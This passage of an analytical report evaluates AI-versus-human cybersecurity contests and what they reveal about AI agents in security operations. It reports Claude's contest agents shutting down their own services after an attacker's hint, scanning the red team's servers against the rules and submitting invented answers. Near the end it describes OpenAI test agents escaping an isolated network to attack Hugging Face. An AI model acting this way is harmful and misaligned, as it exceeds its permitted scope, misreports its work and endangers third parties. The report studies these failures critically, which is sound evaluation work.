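Averaging ratios can also create an advantage where there is none. If the AI side is twice as likely to solve one puzzle and the human side is twice as likely to solve another, the AI-to-human ratios are 2 and 0.5. They average 1.25, which looks like a 25% advantage for AI. Dividing the human rates by the AI rates would give the human side the same 25% advantage. This matters most among the top teams, where it is more likely that each side leads on some puzzles. The true advantage there may well be smaller than 1.69, but checking this would require the results for each puzzle.

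The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. CAI won among the AI-assisted teams, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say it found 41 of the contest's 45 flags. According to Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, there were three puzzles that no AI-assisted team solved.

The human side had eight times as many active teams, so the results don't show that the best people are still better than the best AI. Even if both sides were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 958 teams would probably beat the best of 120. The difference in team numbers could also explain the three unsolved puzzles, since if only one team in 500 can solve a puzzle, a group of 120 will usually fail.

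### Who chose to use AI, and how fast they were

Hack The Box didn't assign teams to NeuroGrid's human and AI sides at random, unlike the Cloud Security Alliance in its trial, though it calls NeuroGrid the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind. The human side was a separate event. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports entering it alone and finishing in the top four. People who build agents for an AI contest may well know more about security than a typical entrant on the human side, which would favour the AI side. The bias could also go the other way if people who were poor at puzzles chose the AI side because they expected to need help.

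The published accounts differ on speed. In the briefing, which uses the median time for each puzzle, the AI side was 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved a puzzle and about 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI side was slightly slower on average across all solving teams. According to Hack The Box's own article, lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower, often because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops.

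A few agents that spent a day in a loop before solving a puzzle would raise the average time but barely affect the median, which might explain the disagreement. All the figures leave out the time teams spent on puzzles they never solved. The speed advantage therefore seems well supported only for the best teams, whose members probably also knew when to interrupt an agent.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI is about 20 times as fast as human teams, because CAI earned 10,517 points at NeuroGrid in 64 minutes and human teams needed more than 24 hours to do the same. Earlier in the same paper, however, they identify the competitor that took more than 24 hours as 0ca, who also entered an AI, so the 20-fold figure compares two AI systems.

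Their results from another 2025 contest, on the security of industrial equipment, do include human competitors. CAI reached 10,000 points in about five and a half hours, roughly ten minutes before the fastest human team. It led for a while but finished sixth, having solved 32 of 34 puzzles. The developers paused it halfway through the 48-hour contest, which partly explains its fall to sixth, but it had stopped scoring almost four hours before the pause.

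### Most of the puzzles were not SOC work

Hack The Box describes the NeuroGrid puzzles as "professional-grade offensive security problems". The subjects included secure coding, blockchain, reverse engineering and forensics. Forensics was probably the closest to SOC work because it involves reconstructing events from evidence. AI also helped least there, with the AI side's solve rate 1.68 times the human side's, compared with 5.15 times in secure coding. If the puzzles were spread evenly, each subject had only four, so the exact order of the subjects isn't very reliable.

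Hack The Box nevertheless concludes that entry-level SOC jobs are at risk, and advises companies to add AI-assisted triage to their playbooks. It also recommends more training, which it sells. The conclusion about jobs and the advice on triage may both turn out to be right, but the benchmarks described earlier are more relevant to them than NeuroGrid, where teams had no queue of mostly harmless alerts to triage and an agent could not lock the wrong person's account.

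### Agents in the strongest teams

In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams, people and agents could compete on the same team. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 agent accounts across 54 teams, of which 46 were active. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points.

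Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75, or about one in five. Hack The Box warns that this association doesn't prove that agents improved performance. Pogorelec (2026) makes the same point in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observing that "the people who least needed help were the ones who brought it". A company with strong security staff is more likely to have people who can set up an agent, so the same teams might have done just as well without one.

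The figures probably also miss a lot of AI use. Hack The Box's rules allowed people to use AI as a "co-pilot", such as for writing scripts or suggesting explanations, but put autonomous and semi-autonomous solving outside the scope. Someone who asked a chatbot for help and then typed in the flag would presumably be counted as human. If the agents followed the rules, their 4.2% of flags measures what they did under close direction, which could be far less than they were capable of.

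Teams have also become faster since 2024. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours into it in 2026, and the number of teams that solved every puzzle rose from 2 to 15. AI probably contributed, but the number and mix of puzzles, the entrants and their other tools also changed, and Hack The Box says its data can't isolate a single cause.

### Did humans outpace AI at Simbian's championship?

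Simbian's AI SOC Championship, held on 8 April 2025, was much closer to SOC work. In its announcement, Simbian described an environment with 100 active alerts from several companies' security products. Entrants, alone or in teams of up to three, would guide AI agents in investigating the threats. Simbian offered $10,000 in prizes and said speed and accuracy would decide the winners.

A preview by Boyle (2025) in *When AI Fights Back* describes the task differently. Simbian's agent would already have processed the alerts and resolved 90% of them, leaving people to find the threats hidden in the other 10%. The judges would consider how many hidden threats each entrant found and how efficiently they investigated. The two descriptions are compatible if people used the agents to investigate what was left, but managing an agent's whole workload of 100 alerts is a different test from finding what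 it missed in the remaining ten.

Two weeks after the event, Security Boulevard published an article by Boyle headlined "Augmented, Not Replaced – Humans Outpace AI in Simbian's SOC Hackathon Champions". Neither description of the contest includes a race between people and AI. If Boyle's preview is accurate, the organisers gave people the ten alerts that the agent had failed to resolve. Someone who found seven of the ten threats would have beaten the agent seven to nil on those alerts, but only because the organisers had selected the agent's failures. They could have produced the opposite headline by giving the agent the ten alerts out of 100 that analysts had failed to resolve.

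The other 90 alerts don't settle the question either, because an alert counts as "resolved" once the agent reaches a conclusion, even if it wrongly closes the alert. To compare people with AI, Simbian would have needed to test an agent working alone and people working without one on the same alerts, all with known answers.

Simbian later published one figure from the event. In a press release carried by CIO Influence as *Simbian Announces Record-Breaking Growth Fueled by Superintelligence for Security Operations*, the company says that more than 100 professionals "proved that human-AI collaboration is 2.3x faster than manual efforts alone". The release doesn't state who did the manual work, whether they had the same alerts, or how many of the faster answers were correct.

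Even if the figure is right, it compares people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't support the headline's claim that humans outpace AI. If anything, it supports the headline's other claim, that AI can help analysts. The Cloud Security Alliance's trial, which was far better designed, found a similar speed-up. Simbian's later leaderboard doesn't compare humans with AI either, since the test gave 100 attack scenarios to different language models, according to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark* (2025).

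### Find Evil!: agents that investigate a hacked computer

The SANS Institute's Find Evil! contest tested AI agents on digital forensics, in which investigators use disks, memory and logs to work out what an intruder did. It began with a demonstration by Rob Lee, the institute's chief AI officer, at the RSA security conference in 2026. His prototype agent analysed a hacked computer's main drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. According to the institute, audience members believed the agent could run the tools but doubted that they themselves could act on its findings during a real incident.

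Entrants had from 15 April to 15 June 2026 to build an agent that extended Lee's prototype and ran on SIFT, the institute's free forensic toolkit. The agent had to correct its own errors without human help and link every finding to specific evidence, such as a file or log entry. It also had to explain its investigation in a structured report. The contest drew 4,413 registrations and 291 submissions, and 123 of the submissions met the requirements for judging.

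In the first round, 90 practising incident responders ran the agents on real case data and scored their work. They completed 1,775 evaluations, about 14 for each finalist and 20 for each judge. Using so many judges reduces the influence of any one person's taste. But if each evaluation covered one agent, a typical judge saw only about a sixth of the finalists, which may be why different judges called different agents the best they had reviewed.

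In the second round, the judges tried to make the agents alter the computers they were investigating by attempting to tamper with evidence, reach files outside the permitted folders and inject commands. An agent that can change the evidence could ruin an investigation by accident or because an attacker has deceived it. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports that almost all 123 finalists blocked these attempts, and attributes this to restrictions in the code, such as read-only access to evidence, rather than instructions in the prompt. This supports the earlier conclusion that limits enforced by the harness are the most dependable defence.

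The institute's claim that fabrication was "effectively ruled out" is too strong, because an agent that can't alter a disk can still misdescribe what is on it. The requirement to link findings to evidence helps more. It would probably have caught the web address that the university SOC's agent made up, but not the picture request that the agent mistook for a database attack, because that request really was in the traffic.

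One finalist, the second-placed agent TRUDI, did have to deal with false information. Its briefing on an intrusion across eight machines contained planted clues. TRUDI searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing at its 54th tool call. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the evidence contradicted the planted clues. In the AIOps attacks described earlier, the false explanation was in the logs, so a search would have appeared to confirm it.

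For the third round, the judges reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the original files. Findings the judges couldn't reproduce didn't count. This guards against rewarding agents that work well only on the cases their developers used for practice, which was a concern with AIDA. The institute's accounts give no scores for this round, so they don't show how much worse the agents did on unfamiliar evidence.

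### What the winning scores mean

The winner was Mulder, built by Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no security background. In one investigation, it made 773 tool calls across 11 computers and 120 gigabytes of evidence. A judge, Luke Pearson, ran it on a test disk and reported that it had "identified 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise" (traces left by an intruder), a recall of 83%.

This is more informative than most of the praise in the announcement, but it covers only one disk. It also leaves out how many harmless files Mulder reported as suspicious, so readers cannot calculate its precision. The importance of the 24 missed traces depends on what they were. An investigator would lose little if they were further copies of a malicious file Mulder had already found, but if one of them was the intruder's hidden way back in, the company could suffer the same attack again.

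Other winners have higher scores, but on easier or less independent tests. FindEvil, which placed fourth, had a recall of 98.6% on a test set of 552 attacks, so it missed about eight. The announcement doesn't credit the test set to an outside group or give a figure for false alarms. Protocol SIFT++, which placed fifth, scored perfectly on a practice case whose answers are public, so its language model may have seen them in training. Mulder had a different test, so these scores can't be used to rank the other agents against it.

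The ranking also reflects qualities other than the number of traces found. The institute says that teams that documented their agents' mistakes did better than teams that claimed perfect accuracy. Rewarding this is sensible, since a SOC needs to know where an agent fails, but it means an agent could rank above a more accurate competitor because its developers were more candid.

The SANS Institute has some interest in the contest's success, because it runs the toolkit that the agents extend and plans to distribute the top two agents with it. The builder of the second-placed agent belongs to one of the institute's programmes, and some of the judges teach for the institute. However, all five winning agents are free and open source, so a SOC can test them on its own evidence.

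The contest compared AI systems only with each other. Experienced human investigators judged it, but the institute reports no result for a person or team working through the same evidence. The institute's announcement says the work in Lee's 14-minute demonstration usually takes people a week or longer, but its page about the winners says it takes an analyst a day.

Pearson's test disk could provide a fairer comparison if ten investigators also examined it by hand. If they found an average of 100 of the 143 traces, Mulder's 119 would be a very good result. If they averaged 140, a SOC using Mulder would still need a person to look for the traces it missed.

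## Live contests in which AI agents defend a network

In Find Evil!, agents examined traces that past attacks had left on hacked computers. In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend a simulated company's network while professional hackers attack it and change tactics based on how the students respond. Anthropic entered Claude in 2025 and 2026. Four of Claude's results are public, and they show how AI agents cope with attackers who adapt to them.

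### How the competition works

The defenders form a blue team and the attackers a red team. Other volunteers build the network, judge the teams, or play the company's staff and customers. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national organisers' rules for the 2026 season, allow up to eight full-time students in a blue team. The network has weaknesses from the start. At the 2026 Pacific Rim regional, each team defended 13 computers, and the organisers had deliberately misconfigured the servers, according to Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026).

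Teams earn points by keeping services such as email and a web shop running and by completing injects, which are business tasks that arrive during the contest. At the Pacific Rim regional, injects included drawing a diagram of the network, writing a password policy and composing a poem about good security. Volunteers playing customers also asked the students for help killing a spider.

NCCDC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives approximate national weights for services and injects. The rules list the deductions but don't set their size. Regions can add detail, and the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League caps the penalty for successful attacks.

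| Part of the score | What counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Required services stay up | Roughly half of the available points |
| Injects | Business tasks completed | Roughly half of the available points |
| Red-team penalties | Attackers get into the network | A deduction, at most half of the available points in the Northeast |
| Other deductions | A critical service breaks its uptime agreement, or the team needs the organisers to restore a system | No national figure |

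A team can reduce a red-team penalty by reporting the attack. The report has to describe what happened, what it affected and how to fix it, and a vague report earns no reduction. In the Northeast, a very poor report can increase the penalty.

This scoring is stricter than a test of whether a defender can fix a weakness. A team that disconnected every machine would keep the red team out but earn nothing for services. Suppose an agent repairs 10 of 20 vulnerable services, but four of the repairs stop the service from working and attackers find another way into three of the other six. The agent's success rate is 50% if only the repair counts, 30% if the service must also keep running, and 15% if the attackers must also stay out.

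Because injects carry about half of the points, a team can also finish well with a mediocre defence. For example, with 1,000 points available, a team that earns 400 for services and 150 for injects and loses 150 to attackers finishes on 400. A team that earns 300 for services and 300 for injects and loses 200 to attackers also finishes on 400, although it ran its services worse and let in more attacks.

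### Claude's four results

Anthropic published the 2025 results itself. The 2026 regional result comes from *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), a blog post by a member of the red team. The result of the national final comes from *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

| Contest | Claude's place | Claude's set-up | Known differences in Claude's favour or against it |
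|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 (8 hours) | 10th of 28 | An outdated tool for running commands, installed by mistake | Attackers targeted it less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 (16 hours over two days) | 6th of 9 | A better command tool | No security cameras to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 (two days) | 5th of 9 | 30–40 agents | No camera, thermal printer or power-plant control panel |
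| National final, April 2026 (two days) | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents | Each student team had eight people |

Claude's seventh place in the final may not be an official ranking. NCCDC's rules exclude exhibition teams from the placings, and Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts ten finalists, all of them student teams. Claude's score would probably have put it seventh. Claude also hadn't qualified in the way the students had, because only the top two teams in the Western regional go on to the final and a student team in fifth place would not have advanced.

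Claude outscored four of the ten student teams in the final and finished behind the other six. The New York Times article concludes that AI can't yet match the country's most promising computer science students, but that is true only of the six teams that beat Claude.

### How equal the conditions were

It is hard to tell whether the missing equipment helped Claude. In the 2026 regional, the power-plant panel controlled lights and sirens, and attackers kept setting them off. Qweary describes one person nearly flipping a table in frustration. Some student teams unplugged their panels and accepted the loss of points. Claude's team had no panel for anyone to attack, but Qweary doesn't explain whether it lost points for that or the judges left the panel out of its score.

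The number of agents also doesn't measure Claude's advantage well. Thirty-two agents can watch more machines at once than eight students, but they are copies of similar software and may overlook the same things. Cost might be a better comparison if Anthropic published what its agents used. Qweary says Claude's team had unlimited tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, while Anthropic gave each student team $100 worth.

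Because of that gift, the students in the 2026 regional weren't a purely human comparison group. Claude finished fifth, and the eight teams it competed against could all ask Claude for help. The national rules seem much stricter, banning student-written tools that use cloud processing outside the contest and online resources that charge a fee. A student team that built its own agent on a commercial model would presumably have needed special permission, so Claude's team may have had tools in the final that its opponents couldn't use.

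According to the accounts, people gave Claude little help in either year. Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who ran the 2025 entries, told Axios (*Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*) that help that year was minimal and usually involved installing software. Two Anthropic research fellows fielded the team in the 2026 regional. The Star reports that the agents in the final worked "with little help from Anthropic employees". These accounts don't rule out a few well-timed suggestions, which could matter a lot if an agent is stuck.

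### An aquarium and a loss of focus

Claude never managed to log on to one of the servers in the 2025 regional, because the server played an animation of an aquarium drawn in text characters whenever anyone connected. The animation filled Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. When the window was full, the harness had the session summarised and gave the summary to a fresh copy of Claude. The summary described only the fish, so the new copy didn't know it was supposed to log on.

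Lucas told Axios that a person would press Control-C to stop the animation. The harness could also have cut off output after a few hundred lines, which would probably have solved the problem in a minute. But its developers would have had to foresee the fish animation, and attackers can produce endless text on purpose.

Another failure is harder to fix. Anthropic had Claude write regular summaries of its progress so it could keep working after its context window filled. This generally worked, but in one qualifier Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped doing useful work. Anthropic doesn't fully understand why.

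The qualifier lasted eight hours, about the length of one analyst's shift. A SOC that uses agents for triage can avoid much of this risk by starting a fresh agent for each alert. This is less practical once an intruder is inside the network, because the defender has to remember which machines the intruder touched yesterday and which passwords someone has already changed.

Anthropic gave its Claude agents separate roles, such as closing weaknesses and responding to incidents. It reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. However, Anthropic doesn't publish the service scores, and Claude had faced gentler attacks in the qualifier.

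### One attacker's account of the 2026 regional

The account of the 2026 regional is less flattering. Qweary, a locksmith in their first season on the red team, attacked the blue teams with a group of AI agents also built on Claude. Qweary's post about the contest is one participant's version, from an opponent of Claude's team who had a new tool to show off. Qweary also believed this was the first sanctioned live contest with an all-AI blue team, but Claude had played in the same regional a year earlier.

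According to Qweary, Claude's team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams and lost more points to attackers. It compensated by submitting what Qweary believes were more inject responses than all the other teams combined, but the volunteer judges found more than half of them nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

The claim about volume can hardly refer to separate injects. Every team received the same ones, so Claude could have completed more than eight student teams together only if those teams averaged less than one in eight. The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *Regional Awards Ceremony* (2026) shows that ten student teams completed 124 of a possible 140 injects in the Northeast regional a week earlier. Claude's agents probably submitted several answers to the same inject, perhaps because they had no information that another agent had already answered it.

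Students often do badly on injects too. In the Northeast, average marks on 13 tasks ranged from 9% to 55%, excluding an exit survey on which nearly everyone scored well. So Claude may have scored more on injects than a typical student team even if most of its answers were worthless, which would explain how it finished fifth with a weak defence.

A company might still prefer the students' answers. If a manager asks which computers still have their original passwords and gets half a list, someone has to finish it, but if the list includes computers that don't exist, someone has to check every line. Although both answers get a low mark in the contest, the invented one could waste much more of the company's time.

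### How Claude's team shut down its own services

On the second day, volunteers told each team to print a message. Claude's team had no thermal printer, so it used an ordinary one and printed a letter to the red team. The letter claimed that Claude had found the attackers' command server and several of their hidden ways in, and ended by boasting that the AI never sleeps. The volunteers then asked where their own message was, so the letter may not have been what they wanted.

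At Qweary's suggestion, the red team replied that Claude had the wrong address for their server and hinted that it should look harder at some of its own services and program files. Just afterwards, another attacker knocked out the defending team's router. When the router came back, the agents started to restore their services, but then began switching services off, apparently because they thought attackers had compromised them. The agents eventually corrected this, but they had lost a good deal of time by then, and many services were slow to recover.

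This is over-remediation, the damage defenders do to their own systems while trying to remove a threat that is absent or smaller than they believe. It hurt Claude's team because a service that is down earns no points and may also break its uptime agreement.

Qweary thinks the message caused the shutdowns, and the timing fits, but the router failed at almost the same moment. An agent that sees half its network go offline might treat that as an intrusion even without the message, and nobody repeated the session without it. The agents' logs could show what caused the shutdowns if Anthropic published them.

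The message was also partly true. Attackers did have hidden access to the team's computers, and one account that Claude boasted of finding was a decoy that Qweary had planted. It was therefore sensible for the team to look harder at its own files. Its mistake was to switch off services on a hint from the attackers, before finding evidence against each one. The harness rule suggested earlier, which requires a search for evidence before any containment, might have prevented some of the damage.

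Human defenders also break their own services. The Northeast league advises students to consider whether a problem comes from the red team or from something they did themselves, which suggests that students do cause some of the problems. Its awards presentation quotes one competitor as saying, "Someone's in our machines, I'm going to do another nuke". Nobody seems to have counted how often students break their own services, so it isn't clear that Claude is worse. However, Claude can act on many machines at once, so it can switch off services faster than eight students could.

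Claude's team then broke the rules by scanning and probing the red team's servers. The national rules call for immediate disqualification of any team that takes offensive action outside its own network. Qweary says the organisers spoke to the team about the rules, and it kept its place in the results.

Outside a contest, the consequences could be more serious. Intruders often work through hijacked computers, so an agent that probes the source of an attack may be probing an unaware hospital or small shop. Limiting such probes in the harness would make sense, because a defender's agents rarely need to connect to an attacker's machine.

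The contest also exposed a risk for teams that use AI only for advice. Qweary reports that another attacker obtained every conversation the blue teams had with Claude during the competition. A SOC's questions to its assistant can reveal which machines the team suspects are compromised and what it plans to do next, so the SOC needs to protect those records as carefully as its passwords.

### The national final

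The final took place on 24 and 25 April 2026 on a network in San Antonio. Two members of the red team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked Claude's team from a hotel suite in Las Vegas, using Claude Code to organise and carry out much of the attack. Models from the same company were therefore used on both sides. Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, but they sometimes went out for food while the attack continued.

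During one lunch, one of Cowen's agents noticed that a blue team had installed new software and left its default password in place. The agent used the password to break in and shared it with the other agents. The article doesn't name the blue team, but it was probably Claude's, since Cowen was attacking that team. If so, Claude's agents made a beginner's mistake that the Northeast league warns students about in its list of advice ("Change your default passwords!").

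The strength of the attack varied from team to team. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) describes two to four attackers for each blue team. Qweary was one of four who attacked the students who came sixth. Claude faced only two attackers, if Cowen and Anderson had no help, but two veterans with many agents may be more dangerous than four people without agents.

Some of the attackers' agents also made mistakes or refused to work. One agent installed malware on the laptop of its operator, Dan Borges, to see what the malware would do. Others refused to touch a simulated water-treatment plant. Qweary's agents were more willing to attack the plant if they had found it themselves and been reassured that it was a simulation. A blue team's score therefore depended partly on how well its attackers could manage their AI tools.

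Qweary describes an attack in which the red team activated malicious software that it had placed on every team's network. Almost every service on the scoreboard went down. Only the sixth-placed student team stayed up, because it had found and removed the software beforehand. By this account, neither Claude's agents nor the students who won had done so.

Finding such software is much of what the competition is meant to teach. Kalen McNab, a member of Dakota State's winning team, said the attackers try to stay "under the radar", so defenders have to look for traffic they haven't seen before. This search is closer to a SOC's hunt for an undetected intruder than to judging an alert, because no rule has flagged anything yet.

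Neither The Star nor Qweary breaks down Claude's score in the final. A company might reasonably let its agents help defend servers if they kept services running but answered injects badly, though it should be more cautious if they earned their place by writing reports while attackers got in and out of the network.

### AI trials around NATO's Locked Shields

Locked Shields is a much larger exercise for professional defenders. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) has run it every year since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes 16 teams and more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. Over two days, the teams defend the power grid, phone networks and other systems of an invented country against about 8,000 attacks. They also have to deal with the press, international law and decisions at the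 level of a national government.

For several years, researchers have wanted to enter a fully automated blue team. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) builds on a design from 2021. Sensors collect logs, network traffic and support tickets in a database, and an AI component interprets the data. Fixed control logic then determines when to take actions such as changing a firewall rule or restarting a machine. Language models could read the tickets, write the commands and draft the incident reports that count towards the exercise score.

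Each team at Locked Shields looks after more than 140 physical and virtual machines, over ten times as many as the students had at the Pacific Rim regional. Dijk and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI was not yet good enough to replace human experts there, because it struggled with situations unlike its training data and raised false alarms, and because researchers had too little labelled data from real attacks. Models have improved since, but that doesn't supply the missing data. To help address the shortage, the group published more than 400 gigabytes of network traffic and six million log entries from the rehearsal for the 2024 exercise.

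They also warned that an attacker might manipulate a language model that controls machines into issuing harmful commands. A year later, Qweary described something close to this in the Western regional. Support tickets could give attackers a similar opening at Locked Shields, because an agent that handles them is meant to act on what other people write.

Some of this group tested AI agents around the 2026 exercise. Pihelgas (2026), a co-author of the 2025 paper, took part in the March rehearsal, where 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. He belongs to a joint research team with the Dutch and Swiss defence organisations and CCDCOE. The team has used these exercises to explore how agents might sort alerts, add context and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. His post, on the website of Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, gives no scores or success rates.

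It describes one useful failure, in an experiment where several machines had the same vulnerability and the agent on each found it separately, at a different time. If the first agent had told the others, they could have dealt with it sooner. But sharing would also spread false findings. If Claude's agents in the regional contest shared a record of what to distrust, the red team needed to fool only one of them with its hint.

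Pihelgas also lists learning to avoid "self-inflicted service outages" among the benefits of returning to the exercise each year. Since the participants are experienced professionals, this is further evidence that people also need practice to avoid over-remediation.

The boldest claims about the main event come from Alias Robotics, which sells the technology. *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the company's system supported more than 60 analysts and ran entirely on the team's own computers, which matters to a defence ministry that can't send its logs to a foreign cloud. The company says the system took 15 to 30 minutes to solve forensic puzzles that usually take a senior analyst two to four hours, and helped to recover a fully compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes.

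Based on the forensic figures, the AI was about eight times as fast as humans, but the human times seem to be estimates of how long such work usually takes. Alias Robotics doesn't describe a group of analysts who did the same puzzles by hand, or state how many of the AI's answers were right. The 14-minute recovery time also doesn't show whether the attackers got back in later. Humans oversaw the system throughout, so the team's final placing, which the company doesn't give, would reflect the work of 60 analysts as well as the AI's.

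## What contest results show about real attacks

The winner of a contest can depend on how the organisers weight the parts of the score. Suppose a human team and an AI team defend identical networks. The judges give the human team 80 out of 100 for keeping services running and 60 for business tasks. They give the AI team 65 and 90. The AI team wins if the two parts count equally, but the human team wins if keeping services running counts for more than two thirds of the score.

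| Weight of services and tasks | Human team | AI team | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 70 | 77.5 | AI team |
| 67% and 33% | 73.3 | 73.3 | Tie |
| 80% and 20% | 76 | 70 | Human team |

The AI team wins whenever services carry less than two-thirds of the weight. It would therefore win under the scoring used in the collegiate contests, which weight services and business tasks about equally. But a hospital that wants an agent to protect its prescription system would care much more about the team's score of 65 on services than its 90 on business tasks.

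A score of 65 for services also doesn't show whether attackers or the agent took them down. If attackers did, the agent needs to respond better or sooner. If the agent shut them down itself, as Claude's team did in the 2026 Western regional, the hospital should give it less power.

### A rank depends on the other teams

An entrant can do equally well two years running and still drop in the rankings because its opponents improved. The student contest picoCTF shows how quickly a field can change. Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles there in March 2025, and Anthropic reports that it came 297th of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%. Kearns and colleagues count only 2,978 teams in 2026. If both counts cover the same kind of team, 297th place would have been in the top 10% that year.

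The 2026 teams also solved far more of the hard puzzles, averaging more than 18% compared with 5–7% in earlier years. The top 50 all solved every puzzle, so the organisers ranked them by time, whereas in 2021 first place finished 5,150 points ahead of fiftieth. An agent that again solved about three-quarters of the puzzles would probably have finished well below 297th, even though it was no worse than before.

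Claude's placings in the collegiate contests don't form a trend either, because the strength of its opponents varied. It outscored 18 of its 27 opponents in the 2025 qualifier, 3 of 8 in the regional that followed, 4 of 8 in the 2026 regional and 4 of 10 in the national final. The qualifier included teams too weak to reach the regional, and the final had the strongest student teams in the country.

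Only two of the results, sixth and fifth place out of nine, come from the same stage of the competition. If chance alone decided the order of nine teams, a team's place would change by about three on average from one year to the next, so a rise of one place is no evidence of improvement. Claude may well have improved by more than its placing shows, because the students in the 2026 regional could ask Claude for help, and a better model would have strengthened its opponents too.

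### What a fair comparison holds equal

Claude's progress in the picoCTF contest depended heavily on its tools. Progress was slowest when a researcher typed the puzzles into the chat website and discussed them with Claude. Claude did far better in the same contest once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools installed. Someone who saw only the first set-up would have badly underestimated what Claude could do.

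Tools are one of at least five things that a fair contest would have to equalise or record.

| Condition | How it differed in Claude's collegiate contests | A fairer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff gave Claude a little help, but the accounts don't list it | Log every human intervention |
| Computing budget | In the 2026 regional, Claude's team had unlimited tokens and each student team had $100 worth | Give both sides the same total budget, including wages |
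| Tools | Claude had an outdated command tool in the 2025 qualifier | Let both sides test their tools on a practice network |
| Preparation | The accounts give no hours for either side | Count time spent on training and on building the harness |
| Attack pressure | Attackers went easier on Claude in the 2025 qualifier | Assign attackers at random and rotate them |

A company would learn more from a contest that gives the human and AI teams equal budgets than from one that gives them equal numbers of members. Anthropic argues that running more agents is easier than finding more human experts. At an assumed $75 an hour, eight analysts would cost $9,600 for a 16-hour contest, and the AI team could spend the same amount on computing and supervision.

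Preparation complicates the cost comparison, because the 500 hours CAI's developers spent on their harness would cost $37,500 at the same rate. But they can reuse the harness in later contests, as students can reuse their training, so a fair accounting would spread both costs over the contests they serve.

Attack pressure is the hardest condition to keep equal across teams, since good attackers change their methods when they find a weakness. Organisers could run the same scripted attacks against every team on the first day, then let the attackers choose their own methods on the second. The first day would give a fairer comparison, and the second would show how each team copes with an opponent who adapts. Publishing the two scores separately would preserve this distinction.

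### What a clean record proves

Even a fair contest is too short to show that an agent rarely makes a serious mistake. Suppose an agent completes 100 independent trials without a wrongful containment. An agent that makes this mistake in 3% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The clean record therefore rules out only error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a SOC whose agent takes 200 containment actions a day could still get about 6 wrongful ones daily.

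Suppose the SOC will accept one wrongful containment a month. At 200 actions a day, that is one in 6,000 actions. Showing with the same confidence that the agent meets this standard would take about 18,000 actions without a mistake, or 90 days of work.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the SOC's own cases. In a contest, many of the suspicious machines really are under attack, so the agent has fewer chances to isolate a harmless one by mistake. If only 10 of the 100 trials involved a harmless machine and the agent made no mistakes on those 10, its error rate on harmless machines could still be as high as about 26%.

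The trials must also be independent, and an entire two-day contest against a few attackers may contain only a handful that are.

### What contests lack, and what they offer

A SOC agent spends most of its time on harmless alerts, whereas a collegiate team knows that professional hackers are attacking it, so its suspicions are usually justified. Mistakes also do less harm in the contest. A student who wipes the wrong server loses points, but the same mistake on a real healthcare network could delay a patient's prescription.

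The contests with live attackers described earlier last two days at most, so they do not test whether an agent can retain what it learned months earlier. The attackers also have only that long to study the agent, while a criminal group could practise on a SOC product for months.

Supporters of contests can reply that most benchmarks have worse faults. One of Anthropic's reasons for entering Claude in contests is that the problems are new, so the model can't have seen the answers in training. People also attempt the same problems, so Claude's score can be compared with theirs. In the collegiate contests, the attackers can adapt to whatever Claude does. OpenSec, by contrast, has no human scores, and its attacker can use only certain methods.

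Anthropic also values the time limit because a few days aren't enough to improve a model. Developers working on a fixed benchmark, as AIDA's did, can keep adjusting an agent until it does well.

These advantages make contests good at revealing failures. A benchmark designer would be unlikely to think of the aquarium animation that defeated Claude in 2025. But no contest has included nearly enough cases to show that an agent rarely fails.

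### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a real attack tested AI on defence under conditions no contest had reproduced. AI agents that no human was directing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, whose hacking ability OpenAI was measuring on an isolated network with some safeguards disabled. They got out of the network and attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to solve the test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

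The intrusion lasted about four days. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran their code on one of the company's machines. They stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers).

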